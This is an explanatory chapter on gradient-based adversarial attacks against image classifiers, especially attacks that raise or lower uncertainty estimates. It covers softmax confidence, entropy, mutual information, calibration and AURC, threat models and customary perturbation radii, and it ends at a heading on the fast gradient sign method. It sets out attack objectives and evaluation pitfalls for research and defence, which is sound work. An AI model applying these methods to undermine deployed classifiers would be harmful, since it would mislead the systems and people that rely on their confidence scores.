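# Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers and Their Use to Test Uncertainty Estimates

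## Classifiers, confidence and measures of uncertainty

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small change to an input, computed to alter the classifier's output in a way the attacker wants. The best-known attacks target the predicted class. For example, a change to a photograph that is too slight for the eye to notice can make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Classifiers also output probabilities, which people use to decide which predictions to act on and which to hand to a human, and an attacker can target these instead. A *label attack* targets the predicted class, while an *uncertainty attack* targets the model's confidence or uncertainty, whether or not the label changes. Gradient-based attacks of both kinds use the gradient of some output with respect to the input.

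### From logits to confidence

A neural network that sorts images into $K$ classes takes an input $x$, for instance a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The last layer yields $K$ real numbers, the *logits* $z_1,\dots,z_K$, one for each class. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

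Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the constant cancels in the fraction, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*.

The label and confidence are computed from the same vector, but one can change without the other. The simplest example is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a number $T>0$ before the softmax. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, a $T$ near zero puts nearly all the probability on one class, and a very large $T$ makes the output close to uniform. With the logits above, $T=2$ lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 and $T=0.5$ raises it to 0.87, while the predicted class remains the first one in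 both cases.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until a loss function is small. The usual choice is the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one example with true class $y$ is

$$L=-\log p_y.$$

The cross-entropy loss is zero when the true class gets probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero. In the three-class example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is true and 2.41 if the third is.

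To lower the loss, the training algorithm needs to know how it responds to each weight. The chain rule gives the answer, starting from the output end. For softmax followed by cross-entropy the first step is very simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Backpropagation, the standard method for applying the chain rule layer by layer, carries these $K$ numbers back through the network. In training, what matters is the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ with respect to the weights $\theta$, with the data held fixed. An attacker does the reverse: the weights stay fixed, and backpropagation continues to the pixels. The result, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases.

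For a linear classifier with logits $z=Wx+b$ this is just $\nabla_x L=W^\top(p-e_y)$, where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. For a small neural network, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), wrote it out by hand. Their network has one hidden layer, sigmoid units (which squash any number into the range 0 to 1) and a single output $g$ between 0 and 1. The slope of the output with respect to input feature $i$ is

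$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}=g(1-g)\sum_{k}w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}.$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the activation of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to that unit, and $w_k$ is the weight from the unit to the output. The formula multiplies the slopes along each path from the feature to the output, then adds up these products. The factor $g(1-g)$ is close to 0 when the output is near 0 or 1, so an extremely confident network can leave the attacker with almost no gradient to follow.

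What the gradient buys is a local forecast. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L.$$

Pixel contributions to that inner product mostly cancel when the perturbation is random noise, but they add up across thousands of pixels when it follows the gradient. The approximation works for any differentiable function of the input, so $L$ can be the training loss or any measure of uncertainty defined below. The attacker can decrease $L$ as easily as increase it.

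### Adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs that a model misclassifies with high confidence after small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. This definition is too narrow for attacks on uncertainty, which may leave the predicted label unchanged. More broadly, an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model's output change in the way they want.

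*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial attacks to 2004, before the work on deep networks that is often taken as its start. That year, Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Two studies in 2013 extended these attacks to nonlinear models. Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to evade support vector machines and neural networks, mainly testing the method on malicious PDF files. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, and found such examples in every deep image network they tried. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of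 them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

Confidence was part of the attacker's objective even then. Biggio and colleagues argued that an input that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to counter, because the defender can shift the threshold a little. A sensible attacker would therefore aim for a high-confidence misclassification. High confidence was a way to make the error harder to counter, and some years passed before anyone treated confidence itself as the target.

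The standard defence, *adversarial training*, trains a network on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put as the problem of choosing weights that minimise the average worst-case loss over a set $\mathcal S$ of allowed perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

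### Measures that need only one prediction

The cheapest uncertainty measure is one minus the confidence, and the confidence itself often goes by the name *maximum softmax probability*, $\max_k p_k$. A second measure uses the whole vector. The *predictive entropy* is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k,$$

with $0\log 0$ taken as 0. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms that is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. The two measures usually agree but need not: (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, and entropies of 0.69 and 1.04.

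Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the maximum softmax probability is misleading as a probability but useful for sorting predictions, a result that has held up well. Their classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 86% on the test digits it got wrong and 91% on pure random noise. They blamed the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the probabilities. Correct predictions still tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

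### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) give the example of a handwritten character that could be the digit 5 or the letter S, an ambiguity that no amount of further training data would resolve. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Their example is a person judging whether a mushroom is poisonous by its looks. The mushroom either is or isn't poisonous, and the person would become less uncertain by learning more about mushrooms.

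A single network with fixed weights gives one probability vector, and from that vector alone nobody can tell the two apart. Separating them takes several models that all fit the training data, so that one can look at whether they agree. There are three common ways to get them:

- A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting, and each draw from that distribution gives a different prediction for the same input.
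- *Monte Carlo dropout* switches off a random subset of the network's units on every pass, as the training method called dropout does, but keeps doing so at test time and runs the input through many times.
- A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks, each trained from a different random starting point, which all process the same input.

For realistic Bayesian networks, the exact average over the weights is infeasible to compute. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) therefore treat dropout and ensembles as two approximations to the full Bayesian network. Each of these methods produces $S$ probability vectors $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(S)}$ for one input, and their average $\bar p$ is the prediction.

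Two measures capture how far those vectors disagree. The first is the *variance across sampled models*, averaged over the classes:

$$V=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(p^{(s)}_k-\bar p_k\big)^2.$$

The second is the *mutual information* between the label and the model's weights, which measures how much one would expect to learn about the weights from being told the true label of this input. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compute it from the samples as

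$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}H\big(p^{(s)}\big).$$

The first term is the predictive entropy, computed from the average prediction. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions, or *expected entropy*. Predictive entropy is therefore the sum of an aleatoric part, the expected entropy, and an epistemic part, the mutual information.

Two models and two classes are enough to see it work.

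| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 | 0.0225 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

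When both models output (0.5, 0.5), entropy is at its maximum and mutual information is zero because the models agree. When one model predicts the first class with certainty and the other predicts the second with certainty, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but mutual information is also at its maximum. An attacker would aim for the last row, where the models agree with high confidence and every uncertainty measure is near zero. None of these measures depends on whether the shared prediction is correct.

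Smith and Gal use the formula to show that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy cannot be negative. Anything that drives predictive entropy down to nearly zero therefore does the same to mutual information. They also expand the logarithm to show that the variance is proportional to the leading term of the mutual information, which would explain why people who used the variance because they had no better measure got decent results. The approximation is rough, but it puts the second and third rows in the right order. The leading term is 0.5 and 0.045 for these rows, while the mutual information is 0.693 and 0.063.

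Papers differ on which measure represents which kind of uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, follow a common convention that uses entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and variance for epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal object that predictive entropy mixes the two. The second row of the table supports their objection, because entropy is at its maximum there although neither model's prediction suggests an ambiguous input. The convention causes fewer problems for a single deterministic network, which has no second model to disagree with, but the network's entropy still doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Mutual information is also limited, because it only measures disagreement among the sampled models. When Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST, they found regions where the samples failed to reflect the full Bayesian uncertainty.

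### Dirichlet concentration and distance to a centroid

Running many models is expensive, and some designs try to get a comparable measure from a single pass. *Dirichlet models* have the network output a probability distribution over probability vectors. The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. Its mean, which serves as the prediction, is

$$\bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k.$$

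The sum $\alpha_0$ is called the *concentration*, and the distribution clusters more tightly around its mean as $\alpha_0$ grows. For example, parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a mean prediction of (0.5, 0.5). With (1, 1), every split between the two classes is equally plausible, and the mutual information is 0.193. With (50, 50), the distribution is concentrated near an even split, and the mutual information is only 0.005. A low concentration therefore serves the same purpose as disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

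In many such models, including the Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales, $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$. The mean is then the softmax, and $\alpha_0$ is the softmax denominator, which an ordinary classifier discards after normalizing. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the reported uncertainty, so an attacker can also alter the uncertainty by shifting all the logits together.

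Another family measures *distance to a class centroid*. In Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), as Ledda and colleagues describe it in the 2023 paper, the network maps an input to a feature vector $f(x)$ and learns one centroid $e_c$ per class. A kernel converts distance into similarity, in simplified form

$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ setting the length scale. The nearest centroid gives the label, and the distance to it gives the uncertainty. An input unlike anything in the training data should land far from every centroid, something a softmax has no way to express because its probabilities must add up to one. The price is that label and uncertainty now depend on the same distance.

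### Calibration: can the numbers pass for probabilities?

To judge what an attack has done to these measures, one needs a score for how good they were to begin with. One requirement is *calibration*. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a model is perfectly calibrated if, among predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. Of a hundred predictions at 0.8, about eighty should be right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) estimates the shortfall by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence and averaging the gaps:

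$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $m$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Definitions vary in detail. The 2024 paper by Ledda and colleagues compares accuracy with the midpoint of each bin instead of the average confidence in it.

Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network was close to calibrated on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident, even on unaltered images. They attribute the overconfidence to training with the cross-entropy loss. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence, so it keeps inflating the probabilities.

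The *Brier score* measures the squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_{ik}-\mathbf 1[y_i=k]\big)^2.$$

A lower score is better. A simpler binary version uses only the confidence, comparing it with 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike ECE, the score needs no bins, and it penalises both miscalibration and a failure to tell easy inputs from hard ones.

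### Ranking: are the wrong predictions the uncertain ones?

A confidence score can have an excellent ECE and still be useless for finding errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) gives the standard example, in which every prediction is assigned a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. This makes ECE zero but leaves no way to pick out the errors. A doctor with limited time needs a score that ranks cases by how doubtful they are.

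*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks positive examples above negative ones in a detection task. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The positives can be errors, inputs from a foreign source, or adversarial examples. The results below all come from tests without adversarial attacks. For detecting errors by softmax confidence, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 97% on MNIST, 93% on the ten-class photograph set CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects figures from earlier work on detecting *out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from a source or class the model was not trained on. With CIFAR-10 as the training data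 and photographs of house numbers as the foreign source, one comparison had softmax at 90.6%, an ensemble at 93.3% and DUQ at 92.7%. With pictures of clothing as the training data and digits as the foreign source, the gap was wider, with softmax at 84.3%, the ensemble at 86.1% and DUQ at 95.5%.

The other ranking score comes from *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only when its confidence clears a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those. Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, show one for a CIFAR-10 network with about 5% error overall: rejecting the least confident fifth of the images brings the error on the rest down to about 0.5%. The area under the curve, *AURC*, is the average selective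 risk over all coverages,

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions. Lower is better.

In an invented example, a classifier makes five predictions with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Four are correct and one is wrong. Only the choice of which prediction is wrong varies, so accuracy stays at 80%.

| Confidence of the wrong prediction | Risk at coverage 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | AURC | AUROC for errors | Binary Brier score | ECE, five bins |
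|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (lowest) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.20 | 0.040 | 100% | 0.101 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 (middle) | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.157 | 50% | 0.181 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 (highest) | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.457 | 0% | 0.241 | 0.35 |

AURC gets more than eleven times worse from top to bottom, though the list of confidences stays the same. The number of mistakes is also unchanged, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the decline. ECE does not track it consistently either. It is lower for the middle case than for the perfect ordering, and with one bin instead of five it would be 0.01 in all three cases. Five predictions are far too few for a serious calibration estimate, but ECE also depends on the choice of bins in larger samples.

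*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that AURC depends on the model's base error rate as well as on the ranking. A more accurate model can therefore get a better AURC with a worse ordering. To reduce this effect, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts the AURC of the best possible ordering, which puts all errors last. In the table that optimum is 0.040, which leaves an *excess AURC* of 0, 0.117 and 0.417. Excess AURC still depends partly on accuracy.

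Papers also compute the area differently. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) uses the plain average above, while *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the range covered. With the second method, the area for the first row of the table would be 0.025 instead of 0.040. AURC values from different papers are therefore hard to compare reliably, and it is safer to use the before-and-after difference within one experiment.

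## Threat models and perturbation radii

A change in AURC, or in any other score, after an attack means little unless we know what the attacker could do. A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, what they know and what they may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For example, an attacker who may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog can always change the label.

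### What the attacker wants

Attacks on the predicted label usually have one of two goals. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), $C(x)$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $x^{adv}$ the altered input. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if $C(x^{adv})\neq y$. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if $C(x^{adv})=y^*$, where $y^*$ is a wrong class the attacker picked. Some wrong classes are much easier to reach than others, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest.

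An uncertainty attack replaces the condition on the class with a measure $U$ to push up or down. Ledda and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, write both directions as one problem over the permitted perturbations $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \gamma\,U(x+\delta),\qquad \gamma\in\{1,-1\}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is an *overconfidence attack*, which lowers the reported uncertainty. It is classed as a threat to the system's integrity, because the system then accepts inputs it should have flagged. With $\gamma=-1$ it is an *underconfidence attack*, which raises the uncertainty and threatens availability, because people stop using the predictions if they all look unreliable.

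Success is harder to define for an attack on uncertainty estimates than for an attack on labels, because an input has a true class but no true uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues argue that an attack on uncertainty does harm by breaking the correlation between uncertainty and error.

The attacker's goal also determines part of what the attacker must know. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, so the attacker needs the true labels. An attacker who wants out-of-distribution inputs to pass as ordinary ones must know which inputs are out-of-distribution. Pushing the uncertainty of every input in the same direction requires neither kind of knowledge, as Ledda and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper. Their example is an attacker with no medical training who raises a diagnostic system's uncertainty about all its patients' data, so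 that the hospital orders more tests than it needs.

### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. A black-box attacker can still use gradients by training a *substitute model*, attacking that with full access, and submitting the result to the real target. Adversarial examples often *transfer* in this way from one network to another. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, and no-box attackers, who have no direct access.

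Most studies of robustness assume white-box access. The 2025 paper justifies this on the usual grounds that the strongest attacks give the most accurate estimate of a defence's robustness, and adds that a defence relying on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption conservative but realistic, because attackers without white-box access can build their attacks on a substitute model.

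An experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows how much the attacker's access to the network matters. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. They attacked it with perturbations computed on three different networks, each time using seven gradient steps and the same radius. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the perturbations were computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when they came from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on unaltered images. A test using only the last set of perturbations would have made the network seem nearly invulnerable.

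A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information and behave like a black-box one, so more knowledge should never make an attack weaker. When a paper reports otherwise, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this *hardness inversion* and treats it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a clear case against one CIFAR-10 defence, where a white-box attack left accuracy unchanged at 79.28% while an attack that used only queries cut it to 20.44%. The white-box attack had followed misleading gradients, so its result made the defence look much stronger than it was.

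A black-box attacker who targets a classifier's confidence needs its scores, or a substitute for them, as well as its labels, because a label alone doesn't directly show whether the confidence has changed.

### What the attacker may change

The usual rule limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$, measured by a norm:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The *radius* $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation norm allowed, and the set of all perturbations within it is a *norm ball*. Three norms are common, and they allow quite different kinds of changes to an image.

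- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ (the formula does not apply at $p=0$). The attacker may change a few pixels as much as they like, which tends to leave visible specks. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three channels change, but an earlier attack counted every channel, so $L_0$ figures can differ by a factor of three. The count is also not differentiable, and gradient methods need a workaround.
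- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length. It permits slight changes to many pixels or large changes to a few.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The attacker may alter the whole image, but no value by more than $\epsilon$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Turning one black pixel white gives an $L_0$ of 1 (counting pixels), an $L_\infty$ of 1 and an $L_2$ of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an $L_0$ of 1,024, an $L_\infty$ of 0.031 and an $L_2$ of 1.74. A single white dot and a faint change to the whole image therefore have almost the same $L_2$ norm.

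Whatever the norm, the perturbed input must still be an image, so every pixel has to stay between 0 and 1, and a black pixel can only get lighter.

The attacker can now pose two different problems. One fixes the radius and asks for the most harm:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}J(x+\delta),$$

where $J$ is whatever the attacker wants to be large. The other fixes the goal and asks for the smallest perturbation that reaches it:

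$$\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_p\quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y.$$

For label attacks, searching for the smallest successful perturbation is closely related to attacking within a fixed radius. If the smallest successful perturbation of an image has length $r$, an attack within radius $\epsilon$ can succeed exactly when $\epsilon\ge r$. The *robust accuracy* is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Knowing $r$ for every test image would give the robust accuracy at every radius, while a fixed-radius attack gives it at only one.

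Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice for large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard for norm balls, even with a single-layer network. Real attacks miss some adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy measured with them is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

Attacks on uncertainty estimates fit the fixed-radius problem better than the problem of finding the smallest perturbation. Uncertainty changes gradually, so the smallest successful perturbation is undefined until someone sets a threshold, such as the uncertainty below which a system accepts a prediction without review. Attacks on labels don't need a threshold because the label changes at a decision boundary, and the attack can minimise the distance to that boundary.

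### The customary radii

Mądry and colleagues set the two oldest radii now in common use. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, they trained and tested their MNIST network at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.3 and their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 (about 0.031). They did not derive either number, but they did point out an upper limit. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. By this argument, an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 must have used too weak an attack.

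By 2020, researchers had settled on standard radii. Croce and Hein collected defences from recent conferences and sorted them by the radius their designers had used. The $L_\infty$ radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for most CIFAR-10 models. Five CIFAR-10 models, the earliest from 2019, used an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. The only model for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes, was by Engstrom and colleagues and used an $L_\infty$ radius of 4/255. Later that year RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, used fixed radii of 8/255 ($L_\infty$) and 0.5 ($L_2$) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 ($L_\infty$) for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues say they took these values from the literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball.

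Radii can be compared across norms because a perturbation that changes each of $n$ values by at most $\epsilon$ has Euclidean length at most $\epsilon\sqrt n$. For CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$, this bound is $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$.

| Dataset and norm | Radius | Values per image | Change per value, in grey levels out of 255 | $L_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ | 0.3 | 784 | up to 76.5 | up to 8.4 |
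| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | 3,072 | up to 8 | up to 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.5 | 3,072 | 2.3 if spread evenly | up to 0.5 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224, $L_\infty$ | 4/255 | 150,528 | up to 4 | up to 6.1 |

The ImageNet radius is half the CIFAR-10 radius per value, but it permits a perturbation three and a half times as long because the image has 49 times as many values. RobustBench uses 4/255 at every input resolution because the $L_\infty$ limit applies to each value separately. For images of 299 by 299 pixels, the maximum length is about 8.1.

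The two CIFAR-10 balls overlap, but neither contains the other. A corner of the $L_\infty$ ball is three and a half times as far from the original image, in $L_2$ distance, as the $L_2$ limit allows. An $L_2$ attacker can change a single colour value by the full 0.5, which is sixteen times the $L_\infty$ limit. A network that withstands one attack may well fail against the other, so robust accuracies measured under different norms should not be ranked together.

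The $L_2$ length of a perturbation also does not determine how visible it is. Mądry and colleagues remark that $L_2$ perturbations of 4.5 on MNIST are large enough to confuse a person. Their own $L_\infty$ radius permits perturbations almost twice as long, but only if the attacker spreads the change in small amounts over many pixels.

### Pixel scales and rounding

Mądry and colleagues give 0.3 for one dataset and 8 for the other in the same paper, and a reader has to infer that the scales differ. That mistake is at least easy to spot. A less obvious one comes from *normalisation*, the common practice of subtracting the mean $\mu$ of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$ before the image enters the network. An attack that works on the normalised values has a radius in those units, and in raw pixels it is

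$$\epsilon_{\text{raw}}=\sigma\,\epsilon_{\text{norm}}.$$

If images are normalised with a standard deviation of 0.25, a radius of 8/255 on the normalised scale is only 2/255 on the original pixel scale. The attack is then four times weaker than stated, and the model looks more robust than it is. With a mean of 0.5, valid pixel values also run from −2 to 2 after normalisation, so code that still clips to the range from 0 to 1 badly distorts the image.

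Saving an adversarial image to an ordinary file can also change the perturbation, because these files store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Neighbouring grey levels are therefore 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. Saving erases any change of less than half that, about 0.002, and rounds a slightly larger change up to a full level, which can put the image outside the radius. Rounding also affects the choice between 8/255 and 0.031, which Croce and Hein list separately. A radius of 0.031 is 7.9 grey levels, so each value in a saved image can differ by at most 7 levels from the original, while 8/255 allows 8.

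Carlini and Wagner complained that earlier work had mostly ignored the need to round pixel values to valid grey levels. Rounding hardly mattered for attacks with a radius of 0.1, but their own perturbations were much smaller. They rounded every result and, when this undid the attack, searched for a fix by changing one pixel value at a time. The search never failed. They also made an ImageNet classifier misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each value, a change of one grey level, which is the smallest an 8-bit file can store.

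Whether an $L_2$ perturbation survives rounding to 8-bit pixel values depends on image size. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.009, which survives rounding. Spread over a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, it changes each value by only 0.0013, which rounding would erase. Attacks on confidence often use very small radii, so their success can depend on whether the attacker can give the network floating-point numbers directly or must supply an image file.

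### Do norm balls describe an attacker?

Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty defence papers. The attacker receives an image drawn from the data and may add a perturbation of norm up to $\epsilon$. This norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual $L_p$ norms. Images at the same $L_2$ distance from an original can also range from near copies to obvious distortions, and increasing $\epsilon$ does not fix this.

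Gilmer and colleagues also objected that few real attackers have any reason to stay inside the perturbation ball. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, and their viewers tolerate the cropping. Spammers compose an image from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five groups by what they may submit, from undetectable changes to any input at all, and found no compelling real case that required undetectable changes.

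They assumed that the attacker wants to cause a labelling error, but attacks on uncertainty are slightly different. An underconfidence attack sends images to a human reviewer, who might notice a cropped or defaced one. The attacker therefore has some reason to keep the change small, although this doesn't imply that an $L_\infty$ ball is the right limit on its size.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get full access to the model and may send it any image, provided that a panel of human judges agrees unanimously on what the image shows. One confident mistake breaks the defence, and the first model to last 90 days takes the main prize. Models must also classify 80% of a set of clean images correctly, which prevents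 them from abstaining on everything. They may abstain on every adversarial image without penalty, so the contest rewards attacks that cause confident mistakes but not underconfidence attacks.

The case for norm balls is mainly practical. Unrestricted attacks need human judges for every image, whereas everyone can assume that an image perturbed within a small fixed ball keeps its label, and two groups who test at 8/255 can compare their numbers. Croce and colleagues call robustness in a small ball necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result on their benchmark does not make a model safe to deploy. They consider the threat model realistic where an attacker can submit a digital image directly, and much less realistic for attacks in the physical world. "Necessary" seems logically right to me, because a network that fails inside the ball also fails against any attacker with more freedom.

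Researchers still use the standard radii despite the criticism. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses the RobustBench values unchanged for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For their 2024 study of uncertainty attacks, Ledda and colleagues took their adversarially trained models from the same benchmark. The 2025 paper on language models still defends explicit limits on the attacker as the way to make robustness results comparable.

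The usual justification for these radii is weaker when an attack targets uncertainty. Researchers chose them so that the correct label stays the same, but the appropriate uncertainty may still change. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, an attacker can shift each pixel by almost a third of the full range, and a model that becomes somewhat less sure of such a digit may be responding sensibly. An underconfidence attack is therefore more convincing evidence of a fault at a small radius than at a large one. Overconfidence attacks don't have this problem, since visible noise is no reason for a model to become more certain.

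## The fast gradient sign method

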